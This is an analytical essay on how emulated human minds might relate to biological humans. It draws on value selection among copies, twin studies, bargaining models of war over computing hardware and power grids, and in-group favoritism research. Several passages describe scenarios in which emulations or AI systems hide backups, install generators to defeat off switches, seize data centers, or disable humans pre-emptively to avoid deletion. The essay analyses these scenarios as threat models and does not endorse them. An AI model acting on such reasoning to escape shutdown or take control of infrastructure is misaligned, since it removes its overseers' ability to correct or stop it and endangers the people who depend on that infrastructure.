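Hanson had doubts about superorganisms but not about selection itself. In 1994 he had argued that copying would make evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Biological evolution is slow because generations are long and children only partly share their parents' values. Emulations could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them, and each copy would start with the original's values intact.

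The values of emulated workers would first change through selection. Suppose technicians scan 1,000 people, and only five of them would rather live on almost nothing than not exist. As wages fell, the other 995 would stop copying themselves, and copies of the five would take the jobs. The typical worker would then have very unusual values, even though no individual's values had changed. Hanson expected lenders to speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. He also thought someone might use drug-like changes or torture to reshape values, repeating the experiment from the same starting point until it worked, though he suspected ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a book by Bostrom, selection might even favor minds that liked living in conditions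 close to slavery.

Hanson expected that, in the long run, selection would favor emulations that earned the most money to fund further copies, so clan loyalty would spread only where it increased those earnings. He thought some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and guessed that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in her values.

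Selection could also weaken attachment to biological humans without creating dislike of them. An emulation who gave a tenth of her income to human charities could afford fewer copies than an otherwise identical one who gave nothing. In the early years, though, many lenders would be human. If they lent only to emulations with a record of treating humans honestly, honesty toward humans would spread. This protection would last only while humans controlled a large share of the money.

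### What twins can show

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies of one person that researchers can study. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously than fraternal twins. An article on the *social development of twins* suggests that having a genetically identical twin may itself foster cooperation. The twins played only within their own pairs, so the study didn't test whether this cooperation extends to other people.

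Segal later studied whether children aged 7 to 13 could match each other's answers without discussing them. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, 53 pairs of identical twins matched more often than 85 pairs of fraternal twins and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. Copies would probably do much better than identical twins, because they would also share memories. Two copies who couldn't communicate might choose the same hiding place or the same hour to attack.

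The evidence on self-sacrifice comes from questionnaires. Tornero and colleagues interviewed 1,443 Spanish twins by telephone, with an average age of 56, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 the statement that they would sacrifice their lives to save their twin. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation and less than half the difference between women and men. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to hit someone who threatened or insulted their twin. If copies resembled identical twins, they might make greater sacrifices for one another without being more hostile to outsiders.

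The 152 identical twins whose families had mistaken them for fraternal still averaged 7.86, so the bond apparently doesn't depend on being thought identical. Only 28 fraternal twins had believed they were identical, too few to show whether the belief had any effect.

In *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017) asked 190 twins how far they agreed with statements such as "I am one with my twin". Identical twins averaged 7.97 and fraternal twins 7.01, and this sense of oneness statistically accounted for much of the identical twins' greater desire for contact and shared experiences. But same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.76, almost as high as identical twins, while brother-sister pairs averaged 6.19. Both kinds of fraternal twins share half their genes on average, so overall relatedness cannot explain the gap between them, though the more similar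 childhoods of same-sex twins might.

If shared experience creates much of the bond, copies should start with a very strong one because they would remember the same life. Shared experience might also unite emulations from different clans. Vazquez (2019), in *Why die for my sibling*, describes a hypothesis that this sense of oneness evolved among kin and later extended to larger groups that resemble families, through physical similarity, words such as "brother", and shared defining experiences. Emulations from different clans would not look alike, but they would all have woken up in a machine after a scan. A political movement could emphasize that common experience, and biological humans could appeal in turn to the childhoods that most emulations would remember.

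Twins are still a weak guide to how clans would behave. Twins do not remember having been the same person, they do not normally have a claim to the same house and spouse, and they do not compete for work with a million equally qualified siblings. The stakes in the game were also far lower than an emulation's survival, and people can say they would die for a twin without having to do it.

### Rival clans and a dominant clan

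If emulations were loyal mainly to their clans, the division between emulations and biological humans might not be the most important one. *The Age of Em* predicts that shifting coalitions of clans will dominate politics in firms and cities, and that clan nepotism will cause more trouble than family nepotism does now. A clan of accountants that had lost a city's contracts to a rival could look for allies among the humans who owned the city's land. Small clans would have the most reason to seek human allies, since the large ones discriminate against them. Emulations could also have ties to humans through living relatives, and psychologists have tested whether such crossed group memberships reduce hostility.

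Such alliances would protect humans only while humans had something to offer. Rivals can also settle their differences at a weaker neighbor's expense, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when they divided Poland in the eighteenth century. Two clans might end a dispute over hardware by dividing the humans' power stations between them.

A single dominant clan would be more dangerous. Dictators have always had to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire or officers would plot against them. A clan that staffed the police, the courts and the power grid with copies of one tested person would face much less of this risk, and could coordinate against humans better than any human group ever has. But it would threaten other emulations too, so they would have good reason to join humans in stopping it. Together they could limit how many police officers or grid operators came from any one clan, if they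 acted before one clan was strong enough to ignore the limit.

Cost would delay the largest versions of this danger. One estimate is that all the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026, which would make only a small army. But a few hundred copies of one engineer might be enough to control an electricity grid. Expensive hardware would also make it more wasteful to run tired workers, so employers might adopt the practice Shulman describes, deleting and replacing copies, while emulations were still rare.

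## Models of conflict over computing hardware

An emulation lives only while its hardware runs, so control of the electricity grid would matter greatly to emulations. Biological humans would need the same grid for heat, water and hospitals, and would also want to be able to switch the machines off if emulations became dangerous. The two sides could therefore fight over power stations and data centers even if neither hated the other.

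Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. John Herz described it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), and Robert Jervis developed the idea in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis asked whether attacking works better than defending, and whether anyone can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, because a side that waits may lose everything and a neighbor who arms out of fear looks like an aggressor.

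In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993), Barry Posen extended this reasoning to ethnic groups in a collapsing state such as Yugoslavia. Once the police and army no longer protect everyone, each group has to arm itself, and its neighbors can't tell whether a new militia will defend its own villages or drive people out of theirs. Emulations and humans would be in a position more like this than like that of two neighboring countries, because they would probably start out under one government and depend on the same power lines.

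Suppose the emulations in a data center install their own generators and hide backups of themselves abroad. Generators can't hurt anyone, and any careful person would want a backup, but together they make the humans' off switch useless. Emulations planning a revolt would start the same way. The humans might respond by adding a second switch at the substation and posting guards there. They would see the switch as a precaution, while the emulations would see it as a threat to everyone they knew. A switch that paused emulations without erasing them would be less frightening, especially if someone they trusted kept their saved states.

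Differences in speed would make waiting harder for both sides. If a parliament spent 30 days debating whether to cut the power, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 82 subjective years for the result. They would have a strong reason to act before the vote. Humans would also fear delay, because the emulations would have 333 subjective days to plan while a human official slept for eight hours. At five times human speed, the debate would last five subjective months, and the official's sleep would last less than two subjective days. Speed would help much more with an attack on software than with one that needed trucks or repair crews, because a faster mind directing them would not make them move faster.

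Backups could make emulations less likely to strike first, since those with safe copies elsewhere could survive a surprise attack. Biological humans would have no such protection, so the emulations' backups might make them more anxious.

### Why rational sides might fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that fighting destroys things both sides want, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to war. If one side has an 80% chance of winning, it could take roughly 80% of the disputed property without a fight and spare everyone the damage. Mutual fear therefore does not fully explain a war, because an explanation also has to show what prevents such a deal.

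One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians thought poorly of the Japanese military. If Japan's leaders had announced that their forces were good, the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan. Humans with a secret way to shut down a data center would have the same difficulty. Telling emulations about it might deter a revolt, but would also help them disable the shutdown method. The emulations could also hardly prove that they had no hidden backups.

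The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The threat of retaliation often helps people who deal with each other repeatedly to cooperate, but it doesn't help here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

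Whether peace is possible depends on how large the advantage of striking first is. If humans and emulations are equally strong, war destroys 20% of the hardware, and whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, each side can expect 52% of the original hardware from a surprise attack (0.65 × 0.8). Each therefore needs at least 52% to remain peaceful, and no division can give both sides that much. If the attacker's chance of winning were only 60%, each side would need 48%, and an equal split would work.

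Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more often makes peace fragile by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

### When power is about to shift

Fearon considers expected changes in power a more common motive for war. Suppose the world's computing hardware yields 100 units of value in each of two periods. A war destroys 20% of this value, and the winner takes the rest in both periods. Humans now have a 0.8 chance of winning, so fighting immediately is worth 128 to them (0.8 × 160) and 32 to the emulations. Peace would yield 200, so both sides would do better than by fighting if humans took 140 and the emulations 60.

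Now suppose that the emulations are multiplying, so that the humans' chance of winning falls to 0.2 by the second period. The emulations can give the humans at most 100 in the first period. To bring the total to 140, they must also promise 40 from the second. But by then the humans could expect only 16 from fighting (0.2 × 80), so the emulations could offer 16 and the humans would have to accept. The best peace the humans can count on is therefore worth 116, less than the 128 that fighting now is worth, so they attack.

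If the humans' chance falls only to 0.5, they can expect 40 from fighting in the second period, and the emulations must offer them that much. Peace is then worth 140, and a deal is possible.

The humans in this example know exactly what the emulations want, and they don't expect a massacre. In Fearon's general account, a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Reading the emulations' minds would remove that fear only if it showed that they would keep a burdensome promise after they no longer had to.

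The result also depends on who sets the terms after power has shifted. In the version in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining side makes the offers. In the second period, the humans would then give the emulations 64, which is what the emulations could expect from fighting, and keep 36. The most the humans could get from peace would rise to 136, enough to avoid war. More periods make peace harder, because the humans would have to accept the worse terms for longer.

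| Humans' chance after the shift | Periods | Who sets the later terms | Value to humans of fighting now | Best peace for humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | Emulations | 128 | 116 | War |
| 0.2 | 2 | Humans | 128 | 136 | Deal |
| 0.5 | 2 | Emulations | 128 | 140 | Deal |
| 0.5 | 3 | Emulations | 192 | 180 | War |
| 0.5 | 3 | Humans | 192 | 220 | Deal |
| 0.5 | 11 | Humans | 704 | 700 | War |

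Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two sides save by avoiding war. If war destroys 20% of the hardware and both sides care about the distant future, war follows when the humans' chance of winning suddenly falls by more than 25 percentage points. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore leads to war in the long run, even though it appears safe in a two-period example.

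### Hardware as a source of power

Emulations could run more copies of themselves on every machine they gained, so the hardware in dispute would also be a source of strength. Fearon describes a similar problem in the dispute that preceded the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more.

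Concessions of this kind do not have to end in war. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, one side demands territory a little at a time. If each piece changes the military odds only slightly, the other side always prefers giving it up to fighting. Humans could likewise hand over data centers one by one and lose nearly all of them without fighting.

War becomes likely when a single concession greatly changes each side's chance of winning, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20% of the disputed property, that chance must shift by at least 25 percentage points to guarantee fighting between patient opponents. One more data center would hardly ever matter that much, but the control room for a continent's electricity might. Humans could reasonably sell emulated minds a data center while refusing to sell them the control room at any price.

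Spending on arms can also lead to war, as Powell notes. Suppose that two equally strong sides each receive 50 units per period in peace. A war would destroy a fifth of the total, so fighting would give each side an average of 40 per period. But if each side spends more than 10 per period in peacetime guarding its generators and switches, all-out war would give each a higher average return, provided that victory would end the need for guards.

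Biological humans might first fight one another over emulations. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to countries racing to develop superhuman AI and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. A country about to gain millions of emulated workers and soldiers could likewise frighten its neighbors into attacking.

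### The case for property and contracts

Law might make peace more advantageous. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between humans and AI systems that have different goals, can plan strategically and are roughly as capable as people. Under current law, such systems are property, and their owners can delete or retrain them at will, with the state's help. An AI that wants to keep pursuing its goals therefore has reason to disable humans first, and humans who understand this have reason to attack the AI.

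In the model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the game the twins played, so both sides attack. Threatening an AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted while letting humans keep nearly all the benefit of their work. AIs would accept this with some payoffs, but small changes to those payoffs make the arrangement fail. An AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting back, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. If the total available is 3,999, no division satisfies both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because keeping it costs them money.

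They recommend instead letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since a side that broke it could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

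Peace is still not guaranteed, because mutual attack remains stable in the final version of the game. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that established law could help both sides expect peace. That is plausible, but during a crisis each side would watch the other's guards and generators as well as its legal actions.

The 1,667 exchanges also depend on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (the lower value people put on later rewards) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discounting is mild. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 3,000, however long trade continues. At one exchange a day, 1,667 would take about four and a half calendar years, or more than 4,500 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,000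 times human speed. Trading with many people at once would shorten the wait, but human customers might still seem slow to an emulation.

The model's prize for winning is probably also too small. It stays at 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing. But emulations that won would own all the machines and could keep trading with one another, so they would lose only the extra value that humans contributed.

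Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme fails if human work becomes worthless and AIs have already bought the resources they want. They think human work could keep its value for a long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, since an hour spent typing costs her an hour of legal fees. An emulated lawyer, however, could copy a good typist whenever spare hardware was available. A human secretary would keep the job only if she cost less than running the copy. She would easily cost less if an emulation cost $20,000 an hour to run, but not in Hanson's scenario, where humans live on investments. Emulations that won a war could stop paying returns on those investments.

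Trade also doesn't determine who gets its benefits after power shifts. In the two-period example, suppose trade raises each period's peacetime yield from 100 to 115. The humans can now receive 115 and then 16, for a total of 131, so they no longer attack. With three periods, they can count on only 147, which is less than the 192 they would expect from fighting immediately. The emulations would still set the later terms and could keep the gains from trade for themselves. Property rights help here only if emulations keep respecting them once they could safely violate them. History offers better evidence than this game about how well trade restrains stronger groups.

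### When the other side is an emulated person

Emulations would differ from the AIs in this model because they would begin with human relationships and legal rights. A woman who uploaded might already own a house and have a pension and an employment contract. Governments would have to decide whether she kept her existing rights, rather than invent new ones for her. Taking them away would give her a grievance that a newly built AI would not have.

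Her conscience could also help solve the commitment problem. Some people keep promises that go against their interests even when nobody can force them to, and employers could test a saved copy for this trait, as Shulman suggested doing for loyalty. But the test would show only what she was like at the time of the copy. A promise made to humans at the start of a 30-day negotiation would be 82 subjective years old by the end. The decision whether to keep it might also belong to thousands of emulations who had never made the promise.

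Human feelings can also make bargaining harder. The humans in the example accept 16 out of 100 because fighting would get them no more. Real people might feel insulted by that share and fight anyway. Emulations would inherit the same pride, and after years of living with humans able to switch them off, they might want revenge even if it left them much worse off.

Copying would also complicate contracts. If an emulation borrows money and then makes 1,000 copies of herself, a court has to decide which of them owes the money. Hanson suggests that emulations agree on terms before copying. This would cover many ordinary debts, but it would be less useful if the copies moved abroad or their clan ran the court.

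### Theft of computer time

All these bargains depend on owners keeping control of their machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect the danger of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilize relations between countries if processor time were easy to steal.

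Theft of this kind would be much more serious than secretly mining cryptocurrency on an office computer. A thief who took over a data center could stop the emulations living there and run copies of himself in their place. If he could do this in a thousand data centers at once, his clan might become a major power overnight. Poor security would therefore increase the advantage of striking first and make power shift suddenly, the two conditions under which the models predict war.

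Recent AI developments give some reason for worry. Salib and Goldstein note that in April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Mythos and decided not to release it publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage by the time anyone could emulate a person.

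Eckersley and Sandberg think it would probably be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them could be safer because there would be more emulations at the start. They tentatively favor publishing methods and software openly, which would reduce the risk if computers could be kept secure but might increase it if they could not.

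The argument for emulations arriving early is stronger if the first ones are as few and slow as current chips would make them, since they could hardly take control of the world's hardware quickly. But an early arrival would also give people less time to make computers secure.

### Making a deal hold

Shared ownership could preserve peace by making war more destructive. In the two-period example, suppose that humans and emulations run the data centers together, so that a war would destroy 30% of the value instead of 20%. Fighting immediately is then worth 112 to the humans and peace is worth 114, so they don't attack. Shares listed in a register would not have this effect, because an army can ignore the register. Each side would need to hold skills or keys without which the machines would work badly. Even then, the humans would attack if the example had three periods.

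Salib and Goldstein mention a harsher version, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AIs valued if they took over. This might reassure humans, but for emulations those resources would include the machines keeping them alive. Emulations would have a strong reason to disable the system first, and a false alarm could kill everyone running on the hardware.

Slowing the change in power helps more. Suppose hardware yields 100 units a year for ten years, and war would again destroy 20%. If the humans start with a 0.8 chance of winning, fighting at the start is worth 640 units to them. If their chance drops to 0.44 after the first year, they can expect at most 417 from peace, so they fight. If it instead falls by four percentage points a year, reaching 0.44 in the tenth year, they can expect up to 647 from peace, and a peaceful deal is possible every year. A limit on how fast emulations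 could add hardware might produce this slower decline, and chip factories are large enough for inspectors to find. But emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to respect the limit for 9,000 subjective years.

A third party could also enforce the original bargain by making the emulations hand over the 40 units they had promised for the second period. It would have to be strong enough to confront them after they had grown, fast enough to act in time, and uninterested in taking the hardware itself. Human courts would be too slow against emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. An AI might be fast enough, but then everyone's safety would depend on it. Joint inspection teams like those Shulman proposed could detect cheating, but someone else would have to stop it.

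The third party would not need to be able to win a war alone, because in the two-period example peace is possible as long as the humans' later chance of winning stays at 0.35 or higher. Fearon points out that a rising power can have good reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Emulations could do this by leaving humans in control of some power stations. If some emulations would defend their human relatives or business partners, that would also keep the humans' chance higher, and it might never fall to 0.2. If all emulations sided with their own kind, they would be stronger in a war, but humans would have more reason to start one early.

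## Laboratory experiments on group favoritism

Whether emulations would side with one another depends partly on how little people need to have in common before they favor each other over outsiders. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, planned to find out by creating meaningless groups and then adding features until people began to discriminate. The boys in his first experiments discriminated before he had added any.

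### The minimal group experiments

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the results in 1971. In the first experiment, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 came to the laboratory in groups of eight. Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments* points out that the boys already knew each other, since they all came from the same year and house of one school. An experimenter flashed clusters of dots on a screen, asked the boys to guess how many there were, and privately told some that they were "overestimators" and others that they were "underestimators". In the second experiment, 48 boys looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and then learned that they belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group". In both experiments, the experimenters actually assigned the groups at random.

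Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other boys. He knew their code numbers and groups but not their names, and he could never give money to himself. Each page had two rows of numbers, and he had to choose one column. This is one of the matrices, with a member of the boy's own group in the top row:

| Recipient | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
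| Own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

The last column gives the boy from his own group 19 points, the most that boy can get, and gives the two recipients the largest total, 44. But it puts the other group 6 points ahead. The first column puts his own group 6 points ahead, but the boy from that group gets 12 points fewer than in the last column. The middle column gives both recipients the same number of points.

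The booklets also contained the same numbers with the groups swapped. In that version, the last column gives the boy's own group the largest amount, the largest total and the largest lead. A boy who cared only about his group's earnings would choose the last column in both versions. If he chose a column further left when his own group was in the top row, he was giving up some of his group's earnings to keep it ahead of the other group.

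Many boys moved to the left. Tajfel and colleagues found that the joint total had almost no effect on how the boys divided the money. The boys tried to earn more for their own group, but they cared most about its lead over the other group, even when that lead cost their group money. They also cared about fairness, so they typically compromised and seldom chose the most extreme column. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, add that the boys were less generous when both recipients came from the other group, although generosity would have cost their own group nothing. In a follow-up, participants still favored their own group when the experimenters openly assigned them to groups at random.

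### Identity or expected help

Tajfel and John Turner built social identity theory on these results. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and their view of themselves depends partly on the groups they belong to. They judge those groups by comparing them with others, so they try to make their own group do better. The boys could compare a Klee group with a Kandinsky group only by how much money each received. If the theory is right, calling people "emulations" might be enough to start some favoritism among them, provided they accepted the name as a description of themselves.

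The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues thought the boys favored their own group because they expected favors in return. Every boy knew others were filling in the same booklets, so he might assume his own group would favor him and that he ought to do the same. In an experiment published in 1993, they paid some participants a fixed sum that nobody else's choices could change, and these participants did not favor their own group. In later work, people gave more to a member of their group when both knew they were in the same group, but not when the recipient would never learn the giver's group.

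If Yamagishi is right, emulations would favor whoever they expected to help them. A very fast emulation would mostly favor others running at her speed, because biological friends would take too long to return a favor. One running at human speed could keep exchanging favors with her former colleagues, and might have no reason to prefer other emulations.

Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, question whether the groups were necessary, because they found that people also divided resources unequally without being sorted into groups. Similarity between individuals might explain some of this, though Tajfel and Turner cite an experiment in which random group labels produced more discrimination than shared tastes without labels. Other critics doubt that the results apply much to ordinary life. *Manufacturing Pessimism*,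 a 2026 critique, objects that the participants usually knew they were in an experiment and could not consider merit, need or past dealings, as people normally do when dividing money. Tajfel and Turner replied to an earlier version of this criticism that few participants had guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did had not always acted on it. That answers the charge that the boys were simply being obedient, but the booklets still gave them little besides the groups on which to base their choices.

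Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu tested both theories in a meta-analysis, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014). On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. If the two sets of choices follow bell curves, a randomly chosen act toward an in-group member would be more generous than one toward an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% without favoritism. The effect was 0.19 when one person divided money and the other could do nothing in return, and 0.42 when each person's earnings depended on the other's choices. Expected help therefore seems to account for much of the favoritism, but some remains when people can't expect any.

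Newer studies have found the same tendency in many countries. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into groups according to how they identified colors and asked them to choose between a selfish and a generous division of money. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. With an increase of that size, someone who was generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to members of her own group 53% of the time. The groups were not quite minimal, because participants had first competed with someone from the other group for a bonus. Favoritism appeared in every country but was stronger where government worked less well. Emulations who couldn't rely on the courts might likewise rely more on one another, although for two other national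 differences the results were the opposite of what the study had predicted.

People may also help outsiders to gain a good reputation. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both ingroup and outgroup members. The same concern could limit favoritism among emulations who still needed human lenders, customers or voters.

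### Favoritism without hostility

Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice: Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate?* (1999) that much discrimination comes from a wish to help one's own group and keep its trust. She thought this wish could turn into hostility when groups felt threatened, competed for the same resources or power, or believed themselves morally superior.

The matrices can't easily separate favoritism from hostility, because a boy who puts his own group ahead also leaves the other group behind. In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (2008), Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv describe a game they designed that separates the two. Two groups of three people play, and each person receives tokens worth 2 units each. A player can keep a token or put it in a pool that pays 1 unit to every member of her own group, including herself.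 By contributing, she loses 1 unit and her two partners gain 1 each. She can instead put the token in a second pool, which pays her group the same amount and also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

Players who contributed nearly always used the harmless pool. When members of a group could talk among themselves beforehand, they gave more to that pool but did not become more willing to harm the other group. *In-group love and out-group hate in repeated interaction between groups* later tested a version in which the same groups played many rounds, and found that having a harmless way to help their own side significantly reduced conflict between the groups.

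Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Even rivals were generally reluctant to harm each other, except where the groups differed over morality. In a second version, players could help the other group along with their own, and greater enmity made them less willing to do so. This suggests that emulations who resented humans might withhold help, such as repairing hospitals, long before they would attack humans.

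Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, describe these motives with a simple formula:

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

Here *u* is how much someone values an outcome, *x* is her own payoff, *x*ᵢ is the payoff of a member of her group, and *x*ₒ is the payoff of an outsider. The numbers *α* and *γ* measure how much she cares about the group member's payoff and the outsider's payoff, respectively. If *γ* is smaller than *α*, she favors her group. If *γ* is below zero, she is hostile to outsiders and counts their losses as gains.

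Suppose an emulation has an *α* of 0.5 and a *γ* of 0.1, so she wishes both groups well but cares five times as much about her own. Diverting electricity from a human town would give emulations 10 units of benefit and do the humans 30 units of harm. She weighs the benefit at 5 (0.5 × 10) and the harm at only 3 (0.1 × 30), so she diverts it. She would accept any harm to humans up to five times the benefit to emulations. Laboratory players could avoid this kind of choice by using the harmless pool, but in a power shortage, emulations might have no harmless way to help their own side.

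In the five studies by Böhm and colleagues, about half of the measurements showed equal concern for both groups, and most of the rest showed mild favoritism without a wish to harm. One study took place among the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia who regularly fight neighboring peoples. The fighting has directly affected most of them, for example through the death or injury of a relative. Yet 100 of the 111 participants showed only mild favoritism when they divided money between one of their own people and a member of a hostile group. It is encouraging that pure spite is so rare, but the finding gives less reason to hope for peace, because the deadly raids happen anyway.

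In another of the studies, 236 Americans made the same kind of choice about two pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. They favored their own side slightly more in the pair they thought was in greater conflict. An emulation could therefore be fair toward other clans and unfair toward humans, or the reverse, depending on whom she saw as a rival.

### Robbers Cave

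Real competition between groups can produce much uglier behavior than the matrices did. In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The boys were white, Protestant and middle-class, and had not met before. The researchers divided them into two groups and kept them apart for about a week, during which the boys named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups then met in a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocketknives for the winners. They insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

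Bringing the groups together for meals and films did little to reduce their hostility, and the boys threw food. The researchers next arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and a truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start until both groups pulled it with a rope. Hostility fell after several days of this. By the end, roughly a third of the Rattlers' friendship choices and a quarter of the Eagles' went to boys in the other group, and most of the boys wanted to ride home on one bus.

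A shared electricity grid might give emulations and humans a reason to cooperate, as the truck did for the boys, who had to pull it together because neither group was strong enough alone. But emulations that could run the grid without human help would not need to cooperate, and a grid that could supply only one side would be more like the tournament prizes, which only one group could win.

Sherif's camps also give mixed evidence on how easily new groups displace old friendships. In some of his studies, boys made friends before he put them in opposing groups, and Tajfel and Turner note how easily he broke up those friendships. They thought it hardly possible that a boy would have changed sides once the competition had begun. But Gina Perry's history of the camps, *The Lost Boys* (2018), describes one in 1953 where the boys had mixed before the researchers divided them and stayed on good terms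 despite the competition. Staff tried to provoke a fight by secretly damaging one group's belongings, but the boys suspected the adults, and Sherif abandoned the experiment.

Perry also criticized the 1954 study because the boys did not know they were in an experiment and the staff encouraged the rivalry they were supposed to be observing. Robbers Cave therefore shows that adults can set two groups of children against each other, but it is weaker evidence that competition alone does so. An emulation would begin more like the boys of 1953, who already had friends in the other group. Leaders who wanted a conflict could still provoke one, and they might hide their part in it better than Sherif's staff did.

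### One larger group, or several that overlap

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio suggest that the boys at Robbers Cave reconciled because they came to think of themselves as one group. They tested this idea with Jeffrey Mann and Audrey Murrell in an experiment published in 1989. In each session, two groups of three students first worked separately on a problem and then met to discuss it. The researchers seated some sets of six together under a single new name, kept others on opposite sides of the table under their old names, and treated the rest as individuals. Students who kept their old group names showed the most favoritism. Those in the single group showed less because they liked the former outsiders more, while those treated as individuals showed less because they liked their former partners less.

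An emulation would remember being human, so it would be easy to suggest to her that she and biological humans share an identity. That suggestion could also mislead the weaker side. In experiments published by Tamar Saguy and her colleagues in 2009, one group had the power to distribute extra course credits. When the two groups talked about what they had in common, the weaker group expected fair treatment, but the stronger group still kept more of the credits for itself. Biological humans who heard emulations speak warmly of a shared humanity might also expect fair treatment and give up their control of the power supply too soon.

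People can also belong to the same group in one respect and to different groups in another. In 1978 Jean-Claude Deschamps and Willem Doise had boys and girls rate how well each sex had done at some tasks. The children favored their own sex, but not when the researchers had also divided them into a red team and a blue team that each included both sexes. In later experiments, adding a second division like this often helped people who shared one group with the person judging them, but those who shared neither group still fared worst. One division can also matter more than another. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, discusses a study of children in Hong Kong in which gender mattered more than ethnicity.

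Belonging to some of the same groups as emulations would protect some humans better than others. A biological accountant in São Paulo might share a profession, a city and several cousins with an emulated one. A farmer with no emulated relatives and no trade with emulations would share little with them except a human past. If most emulations were copied from a few hundred people, as in Hanson's scenario, far more humans would be in the farmer's position.

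### A boundary that people can cross in one direction

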